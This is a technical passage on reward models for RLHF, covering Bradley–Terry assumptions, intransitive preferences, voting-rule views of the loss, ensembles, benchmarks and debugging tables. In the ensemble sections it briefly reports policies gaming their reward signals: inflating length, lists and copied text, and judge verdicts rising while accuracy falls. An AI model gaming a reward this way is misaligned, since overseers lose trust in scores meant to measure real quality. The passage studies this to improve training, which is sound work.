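In the earlier maze, adding a constant at every step changed whether the agent would leave, and centring the rewards can have the same effect. Suppose one plan takes 4 steps with a reward of 0.5 each and then ends, while another takes 10 steps with a reward of 0.3 each. The totals are 2 and 3, so the longer plan is better. If the developer centres the rewards by subtracting 0.3 from each step, the totals become 0.8 and 0, and the shorter plan is better. Subtracting more than about 0.17 per step reverses the ranking.

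Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the order of the plans if no episode can end. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 per step raises every infinite return by 100, but it raises the return of a plan that ends after 10 steps by only 9.6. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, end states have zero reward and zero shaping potential, so adding a constant to all the other steps does not count as potential shaping. A reward of zero for continuing must therefore mean "no better or worse than having stopped", and centring the rewards on an average does not ensure this.

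Most reward models for text give one reward to the whole response, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't favor longer responses. If the policy instead received an extra 0.01 for every token, a response 400 tokens longer than another would gain 4 more units of reward. With β = 1, that would make the policy's odds of producing it rather than the shorter one about 55 times higher.

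## What is learned when judgements do not follow the model

Human judgements may not follow the Bradley–Terry model for any set of rewards. Training still produces rewards, and a developer can't detect the problem by looking at them. Their meaning then depends partly on which pairs annotators compared and who the annotators were.

### What the model forbids

The model rules out cycles. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time, which is called weak stochastic transitivity. Models that add independent noise of the same shape to every reward, including Thurstone's, also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) defines as requiring, under the same conditions, that A's win rate against C be at least the larger of the other two win rates. The Bradley–Terry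 model also requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C.

Suppose that A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often.

| Requirement | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 75% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 90% |
| Thurstone's Case V | 91.1% |

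A win rate of 80 per cent would be compatible with a clear ranking of the three responses, but not with either model.

The formula also leaves out the annotator, so it assumes that all annotators share the same rewards. Bradley's two pork tasters, who preferred meat from pigs fed different diets, violated this assumption. Even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, the pooled judgements usually don't, because an average of several logistic curves is not generally a logistic curve.

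### A test on three responses

Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the reward differences cancel. Under the model, the sum

S = log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A)

is therefore zero. To test this, estimate each term from the observed wins. The standard error of S is roughly the square root of the sum of 1/wins + 1/losses over the three pairs. If S is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the data reject the model at the 5 per cent level.

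If annotators compare each pair 100 times and prefer A to B 75 times, B to C 75 times and A to C 80 times, the log-odds give S = 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81, with a standard error of 0.41. S is 1.97 standard errors from zero, so the data just reject the model at the 5% level. With ten comparisons per pair, the standard error would be 1.30, and the same win rates would not reject the model.

Responses can fail to fit the model without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a linear part, which a single score per item can explain, and a cyclic part. Here the cyclic part is S/3, or 0.27 for each pair. Subtracting it leaves log-odds of 0.83 for A over B, 0.83 for B over C, and 1.66 for A over C, which is the sum of the first two. The linear part is much larger than the cyclic part, so the ranking remains A, B, C.

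Failing to find a cycle is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since the sample may be too small. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual test and takes as the null hypothesis that transitivity fails. For three responses, the test measures how strongly the data contradict each of the two possible cycles. Each pair that contradicts a cycle adds 2n · KL(observed win rate ‖ 1/2) to that cycle's total, where n is the number of comparisons per pair, and the test statistic is the smaller of the two totals. In the example, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" gets 38.5 from the one pair that contradicts it, and the opposite cycle gets 52.3 from two pairs. The statistic is therefore 38.5, far above the 5 per cent critical value of about 4.23, which is strong evidence of transitivity. The 300 judgements therefore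 support a ranking, even though they cast doubt on the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

Both tests need repeated comparisons of every pair in the loop. Reward datasets rarely have them, and if each response appears in only one pair, as Sun and colleagues describe, there are no loops to test.

### Violations in human judgements

Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of comparison. Toyoda cites reports of intransitive choices in psychology, going back to one by Amos Tversky in 1969, and of intransitive results in e-sports. Thurstone's fitted scale contradicted the direct vote on homicide and rape, but this could be chance, because the majority was only about two standard errors above one half and the pair was one of 171.

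*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) tested whether human votes from a public chatbot leaderboard follow the model. It fitted scores to half the votes and used the other half to estimate the squared gap between actual and predicted win probabilities, summed over all pairs. It set a threshold that this estimate stayed below in 95 per cent of datasets simulated from the model. The estimate exceeded the threshold in about 10 per cent of random splits of the votes for small groups of chatbots, and in about 60 per cent for the 21 chatbots that appeared most often.

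This is a significant departure, but its cause is unclear. The players are chatbots answering many different prompts, so one may beat another on code and lose to it on poetry. The test also tracked which answer came first, so a preference for the first answer would count as a departure even if people's underlying preferences fitted the model perfectly. The result doesn't measure how often human preferences among several responses to one prompt form a cycle.

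The frequency of cycles can indicate what kind of disagreement exists among raters. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, five raters rank four designs for each prompt. If the raters ranked at random, the majority preferences among any three designs would form a cycle about 7 per cent of the time. Cycles should be rarer than this if raters share a weak taste and their judgements are noisy, and more common if they belong to factions with consistent but unrelated tastes.

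If preferences are random enough, a large set of responses will almost certainly contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. If each group independently has a 7 per cent chance of containing a cycle, 100 groups have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing at least one. But human preferences are not random, and a cycle among three nearly equal responses may matter little in practice.

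The evidence of violations is clearer in the preferences of language models, which matters when developers use them as annotators. *Multiple latent orderings* found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity for every combination of model and dataset tested. No single ranking with independent noise could explain them.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues work out what the comparison loss finds when the model is wrong. Let p be the true probability that the first response in a pair wins, and q the predicted one. The expected loss on that pair is

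−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),
KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

H(p) comes from the annotators' own inconsistency and does not depend on the rewards. Averaging over the dataset therefore gives

expected loss = constant + Σ w · KL(p ‖ q),

where the sum runs over pairs and w is the share of comparisons that each pair receives. With unlimited data, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. (This assumes that the network can represent that model and that training finds the minimum.)

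If the judgements follow the model, every KL term can be zero at once. The shares then affect, through connectivity, how quickly the fit improves, but they don't affect the final fit. If the judgements don't follow the model, a better fit to one pair may require a worse fit to another, and the shares determine the compromise.

A cycle of preferences shows how much this can matter. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters, whose rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a randomly chosen rater judges each comparison, each of these majority preferences wins 67 per cent of the time. The table gives the best-fitting rewards, centred at zero, for different shares of comparisons among the three pairs.

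| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 | A, B, C |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | B, C, A |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0 | −0.37 | 0.37 | C, A, B |

The raters and their preferences are the same in every row, yet any of the three responses can come first. In the second row, the model predicts that A beats C 68 per cent of the time, but C beats A 67 per cent of the time. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct this. Weights like those in NormBT would change the result in the same way as changing the proportions.

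Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 16 items. They started with probabilities that followed the model exactly, then changed them so that no rewards could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. If all pairs are equally common, moving three equal responses from even odds to the cycle above is such a change. The table shows the average error in the win probabilities and the typical error in the rewards, measured from the closest model.

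| Comparisons | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, model fails | Reward error, model holds | Reward error, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.242 | 0.253 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.152 | 0.150 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.073 |

The learned rewards approach the same target whether or not the judgements follow the model. The probabilities remain less accurate when the judgements don't follow it, by about four percentage points at 131,072 comparisons. Both probability errors were still falling at that point, but more data can't bring the error to zero when the judgements don't follow the model.

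### Winners made by editing the loser

The way a developer creates pairs can also determine whether the model fits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it does if, for each prompt, the winner and loser come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The reward is then

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)).

Suppose a good writer produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bad writer produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The developer always labels the good writer's response the winner. A beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B beats A with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The odds are 6 to 1, which matches rewards of log 6 for A and 0 for B.

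Independence is sufficient for the win probabilities to follow the model, but not necessary. If they follow it, some independent pair of distributions would produce them, but the actual pairs may have arisen differently. Pukdee and colleagues therefore treat strong dependence as a warning sign rather than proof that the model is wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a winner made by editing the loser, like the improved responses in Llama 3's training data. If the edited version always wins against its original, no finite reward difference fits that pair exactly. Edits can also produce a cycle. One editor might make a response more accurate, another might make the result friendlier, and a third might shorten it until it matches the original. Each edit would enter the data as an improvement, and no set of rewards could fit all three. Independence is hard to test with long texts,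 as Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer usually knows whether the pairs came from edits.

### Annotators who want different things

Suppose that 70 per cent of annotators favour A by 1 unit of reward and 30 per cent favour B by 4. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model. A wins a randomly assigned comparison with probability

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517.

The fitted model gives A a reward 0.07 higher than B's. Yet the average of the annotators' own reward differences is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B.

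The discrepancy arises because each comparison counts at most once, however strongly the annotator feels. Even if the minority favoured B by 40 units instead of 4, A would still win 51.2 per cent of comparisons. The reward model would rank A first in both cases, and its predictions for this pair would be accurate.

B may not be the better choice, because the average treats one unit of reward as worth the same in both groups, and each group's unit depends on the noise in its own judgements. If the minority's judgements are a quarter as noisy, its difference of 4 represents the same strength of feeling as the majority's difference of 1, and an average that corrected for this would favour A by 0.4. We can't tell from comparisons alone whether the minority feels more strongly or judges less noisily.

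### The loss as a voting rule

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, the Borda score of a response is its chance of winning against a randomly drawn opponent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that the best-fitting rewards rank responses by their Borda scores, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. The theorem assumes that each response's reward can be chosen freely, that a finite best fit exists, and that the compared responses are drawn independently.

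At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, so each response's predicted win rate against a random opponent equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate increases with the reward, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward.

A ranking by Borda score can go against the majority. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 70 per cent and A's is 60 per cent. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's.

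Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A would come first because it wins two contests. Relabelling that seems only to remove noise can therefore change which response the reward model scores highest.

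Borda scores also depend on which other responses are in the pool. In the earlier cycle, A, B and C tie if all pairs are equally common. Adding a paraphrase of C that ties with C and performs exactly like it against A and B changes the scores, even though nobody's opinion has changed. B's average win rate rises to 56 per cent because B usually beats both versions, while A's falls to 44 per cent and C's stays at 50. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular concern for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

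The match with Borda scores also depends on the fitting method. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, analyse a spectral method, which calculates scores from a matrix of win rates instead of minimising the comparison loss. They show that departures of order 1/√n from the model, where n is the number of items, are enough to make the spectral method's ranking differ from the Borda ranking.

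There are two main replies to these criticisms. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) argues that, under mild assumptions about real preference data, RLHF respects majority preferences and gives the highest score to any response that wins a majority against every other response. It stresses that usually at most one person labels each comparison. That makes the five-annotator example less typical of real datasets, although one person's label is weak evidence of what most people would choose.

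The other reply is that a vote-like rule may be what we want. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others strongly dislike. It also limits the influence anyone can gain by having, or claiming to have, very strong preferences. But it can favour bland answers, and it may neglect a minority with much more at stake. If answer B warns 30 per cent of users about a dangerous drug interaction, a narrow majority for the simpler answer A is a poor reason to prefer A.

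### Models that relax the assumptions

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) offers an alternative that can represent cycles by giving each response a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the vectors for A and B are (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that A beats B are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Swapping the responses changes the sign, as log-odds require. Three vectors of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the cycle in which each response beats the next 67 per cent of the time.

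The evidence that developers need a model that can learn cyclic preferences is limited. The paper tested its model on four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. It constructed the cycles from ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, choosing the winners of different pairs by different qualities. Results on these datasets can show that the model is able to learn cycles, but not that annotators produce them.

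A model with cycles also doesn't provide a single reward for a policy to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three-response cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that the approach has the best possible welfare guarantees in the setting they survey, but it requires a different training procedure from ordinary RLHF.

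Another alternative is to give each response a probability distribution over scores. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the probability that A beats B is the probability that a score drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from B's. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel distribution with the same scale. A distribution with two peaks can represent a response that some annotators think is excellent and others think is poor.

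Such a model can also represent some cycles. Suppose that A's score is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three averages are 5, so a policy trained on the average score would not distinguish between them. The model also draws the two scores independently, so it cannot represent whether the people who like A are the same people who dislike B.

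The paper's 32-billion-weight model averages 74.2 per cent over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-weight Bradley–Terry model. But the Bradley–Terry model does better on two of the four, including the one based on human preferences, where it scores 68.3 against 63.9. The models also have different backbones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a distribution.

A third approach fits a separate reward for each group of annotators. In the 70–30 example, it could recover a lead of 1 for A in one group and a lead of 4 for B in the other. *Multiple latent orderings* found that several underlying rankings predicted language models' preferences better than one, which supports the general idea but is not direct evidence about people.

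The main difficulty is finding the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the mixture of annotators, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, if half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, each response wins every pairing half the time. The same is true if all six possible rankings are equally common. Rankings would distinguish the two populations, and so would a record of which comparisons each person made. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the second only a third do.

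Even after identifying the right groups, the developer has to decide how to combine their rewards. In the 70–30 example, choosing by the number of annotators favours A, while averaging the reward differences favours B. Minimising the largest loss to either group also favours B, since the minority loses 4 units if A is chosen and the majority loses only 1 if B is chosen. The last two rules require the groups' rewards to be in a common unit, which the groups' separate comparisons do not establish.

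## Checking a fitted reward model

The first check on a reward model is whether its loss on held-out comparisons is below log 2 (about 0.693), the loss of a model that gives every response the same reward. If the loss is higher, the model has either learned nothing useful or become overconfident.

Annotator disagreement limits how far the expected loss can fall below log 2, as the decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues implies. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the same response in every pair, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.611. If they split evenly on half of the pairs and nine to one on the rest, the average majority is still 70 per cent, but the lowest possible expected loss is 0.509. A held-out loss of 0.62 would therefore be close to the minimum in the first case but well above it in the second.

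Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, also has a ceiling, usually below 100 per cent. Suppose that 80 per cent of annotators prefer the same response in every pair, and the test set has one judgement per pair. A perfect model then matches 80 per cent of the judgements, although two randomly chosen annotators agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model can therefore match annotators more often than they match each other. In general, if two annotators agree at rate a, the highest possible accuracy lies between a and

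(1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

If two annotators agree on 75 per cent of pairs, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between 75 and 85 per cent. It is about 75 if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and about 85 if the majority is equally large in every pair. A model with 75 per cent accuracy could therefore be at the ceiling or as much as ten points below it. Collecting several judgements on each of a few hundred pairs would help to estimate the ceiling.

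The next check is to group the held-out pairs by the size of the predicted reward difference and measure accuracy in each group. Accuracy should rise with the difference and, if the model is calibrated, match the predicted win probabilities. If accuracy is the same in every group, the size of the difference doesn't indicate how likely a prediction is to be correct. The groups must be fairly large, since an accuracy of 75 per cent on 100 pairs has a standard error of more than four points.

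*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) checks the size of reward differences using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Otherwise, training might push a policy towards "red" over "green" more strongly than away from a wrong answer.

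### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two reward models score the same 200 held-out pairs and favour the same response in every pair. Both are right on 145 of them, or 72.5 per cent. The first gives a reward difference of 2.2 in 100 pairs, of which it gets 90 right, and a difference of 0.2 in the other 100, of which it gets 55 right. The second gives a difference of 3 in every pair.

| Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Held-out loss after fitting a temperature |
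|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.5% | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Second | 72.5% | 0.874 | 0.588 |

Most of the gap in loss is due to scale, and dividing the second model's rewards by about 3.1 removes that part. The remaining gap of 0.08 exists because the first model separates clear pairs from close ones and the second does not. This remaining gap has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

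Either model can be used to pick the better response in these pairs, but the first is better for training a policy. With β = 1, training on the first model would multiply the odds of the favoured response by 9 in clear pairs and by 1.2 in close ones. Training on the second, even after rescaling, would multiply them by 2.6 in every pair. If the two losses had been equal after fitting temperatures, these data would give no reason to prefer either model.

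### New prompts and other models' responses

Held-out pairs usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so they have the same topics, the same annotators and responses written by the same language models. Good results on them don't guarantee good results on other kinds of prompts or on responses from the policy that the developer wants to train.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human annotators. A reward model trained only on responses from UltraFeedback correctly ranked 76.2 per cent of other UltraFeedback pairs, but only 58.7 per cent of pairs written by the policy, a version of Pythia-2.8B. A reward model trained on the policy's own responses instead correctly ranked 63.0 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0 per cent of the policy's pairs. A developer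 who tested only on UltraFeedback would have chosen the model that was worse at ranking the policy's responses.

If one family of language models wrote most of the test responses, the test could favour reward models built on that family. Malik's team collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own backbone's family higher than other reward models do. The effect was slight but held across different training datasets.

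### Statistics that depend on the offset or scale

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes some common statistics without changing which response gets the higher reward.

| Statistic | Changes with a constant per prompt | Changes with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy; order of responses to one prompt | No | No |
| Held-out loss; calibration error | No | Yes |
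| Average reward difference; variance among responses to one prompt | No | Yes |
| Average reward; variance across prompts; share of responses above a threshold | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the statistics in the last two rows, held-out loss and calibration error can be compared between reward models on the same judgements, because a model with the wrong scale predicts those judgements worse.

Raw average rewards can mislead when they come from different reward models. In experiments by Haque and colleagues, stories by the small language model Pythia-70M had an average reward of 6.61, while stories by the larger Pythia-160M had an average of −8.52. A different reward model produced each figure, so the gap can't show which language model writes better stories. Policy training later raised the average reward by 1.36 for one model and by 0.72 for another, also on separate scales. Haque and colleagues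 divided each gain by the spread of the rewards and estimated in both cases that the trained policy would beat the original about 60 per cent of the time. Dividing by the spread removes the unit, but constants that differ between prompts still widen the spread and pull this estimate towards 50 per cent.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that reward models with nearly equal held-out accuracy can disagree widely when used. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news without factual errors. For the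 news task, the reward models learned from labels on single examples instead of comparisons. The table gives average held-out accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Weights | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

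The 25 models in each cell look interchangeable when judged by accuracy alone. The researchers then used each 3-billion-weight model to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries. On average, each model gave its own pick a reward of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models with the same pretraining gave these picks an average of 2.63. Models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, so by their scores the improvement over a random summary was only about three quarters as large. Two models with different pretraining chose the same summary 26 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for two with the same pretraining. Larger models did not match more often, since the figures for the smallest models were 30 and 59 per cent.

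Every 2,000 steps of policy training, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models had different pretraining. The human comparisons had determined the rewards well enough for responses like those in the dataset, but the policy was moving towards responses whose rewards depended more on the seed.

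### What ensembles fixed

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, which had either different pretraining or the same pretraining and different fine-tuning. They combined the five scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, and found only small differences between these rules. They used a larger T5 reward model as the judge. When the 3-billion-weight models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the pick beat the original policy's summary 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90.0 per cent with an ensemble that had different pretraining.

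The next table gives the judge's average reward after policy training on Reddit summaries with three values of the KL penalty coefficient β, using the mean of each ensemble.

| Weights in each reward model | β | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
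| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With the 770-million-weight models, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 made the results worse except for the ensemble whose members had been pretrained differently. With the smallest models, the same change made the results worse in every case, but least for that ensemble. These figures may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. When PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those comparisons, was the judge, further training made responses worse in more cases.

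Ensembles did not fix mistakes that all their members shared. In the conversation task, lists made up about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected replies in the dataset, but about half of the policy's replies after training with an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer ones, and policy training greatly amplified this preference. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which made factual errors easier to avoid. The held-out pairs contained few responses this extreme, so accuracy on them did little to reveal these problems.

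### Later work on ensembles

Averaging n reward models shrinks their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n but leaves shared errors intact. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for policies: a policy trained on the average of many reward models approaches one trained on the true reward if the errors are unbiased, but not if the models share errors. The paper also shows that the damage from errors can grow exponentially as β falls. This is because, in the formula for the best policy, an error of 0.5 in one response's reward multiplies its odds by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.1.

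Using different language models does not guarantee different errors either, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems using the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the average verdict kept rising. These judges were prompted language models, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models fitted to comparisons.

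Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a warning. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and held the policy closer to its starting point on responses where the ten rewards varied most. In a toy problem with three possible responses, this reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39 to 0.15 per cent. The toy problem assumes independent errors that average zero, the case where the method should work best. The method would not have detected the problem with the lists, because every model in the ensemble gave them high rewards. Each model's rewards also need to be centred before the spread between models is meaningful.

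### Benchmarks and policy training

A benchmark saves the developer from collecting new test pairs, but its scores are useful only if they predict how well the reward model will work. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after policy training.

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots, and for most prompts the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The best model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 per cent overall but only 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions. Newer reward models have probably done better.

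Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models with how well each model picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the score and the average result was 0.87. They then trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
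|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different family or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models but was little help in choosing among the decent ones. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, barely improved the policy, and the best policy came from one that scored only 55.6. Differences in reward scale may explain part of this, since most runs used the same β. Malik and colleagues tried a lower β with the mismatched reward models, and the gap remained.

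Razin and colleagues give another reason why accuracy can fail to predict training results. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward among the responses a policy writes to a prompt. If a policy writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 2, the variance is 1, and the average reward rises by 0.5 per unit change in the log-odds. If the rewards differ by 0.2, the responses are ranked the same way, but the variance is 0.01 and the slope is only 0.05. Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so they put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

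The test used five reward models trained on different mixtures of data, and a sixth made by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping the responses in the same order.

| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
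| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Squeezed ArmoRM scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the improvement in ArmoRM's score was 0.83 for variance, −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback, and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement. High variance isn't enough either, because in a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and ArmoRM's score did not rise by a corresponding amount.

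A sensible procedure is to use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, then measure accuracy and variance on the policy's own responses. A short training run with each remaining candidate can show which one to use, as long as people or an independent model judge the results.

### Common faults

When the loss stays at 0.693, printing some reward differences can help find the cause. If they are all exactly zero, the program may be scoring the same text twice, for example because it cut off both inputs before the responses began. If they vary between pairs but stay the same during training, the optimiser is probably not updating the weights. Haque and colleagues found a fault of this kind in policy training, where the software had silently frozen the weights that were meant to be trained. A quick test is to train on twenty pairs for many steps, which should bring the loss close to zero.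 If it does, the code probably works, and the labels are the next thing to check.

To test whether the reward model favors length, one can add sentences that carry no information to a response and score it again. The reward should not rise. Lower accuracy on pairs where the shorter response won is weaker evidence of this preference, because if annotators usually prefer longer responses for good reasons, a larger share of those pairs will be mislabeled.

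| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays at 0.693 and all differences are zero | The program reads the same text or padding for both responses | Check where the program cuts and pads the text, and which token it scores |
| Loss stays at 0.693 but differences vary | Frozen weights, a very low learning rate or scrambled labels | Train on twenty pairs, then read some labels by hand |
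| Reward differences keep growing | The network is memorising pairs, or too few labels conflict to limit the scale | Stop when held-out loss rises, penalise large rewards, or fit a temperature |
| Both rewards in each pair drift together | The loss does not fix the offset | Centre the rewards before any use that depends on zero |
| Average rewards drift between prompts | Each prompt has its own free constant | Subtract the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, or collect comparisons across prompts |
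| Longer responses get higher rewards regardless of content | Annotators like length or use it as a shortcut | Add pairs in which the shorter response is better, and track length during policy training |
| The model misranks nearly identical responses | Similar vectors produce weak updates | Reweight pairs by distance, as Xie and colleagues do |
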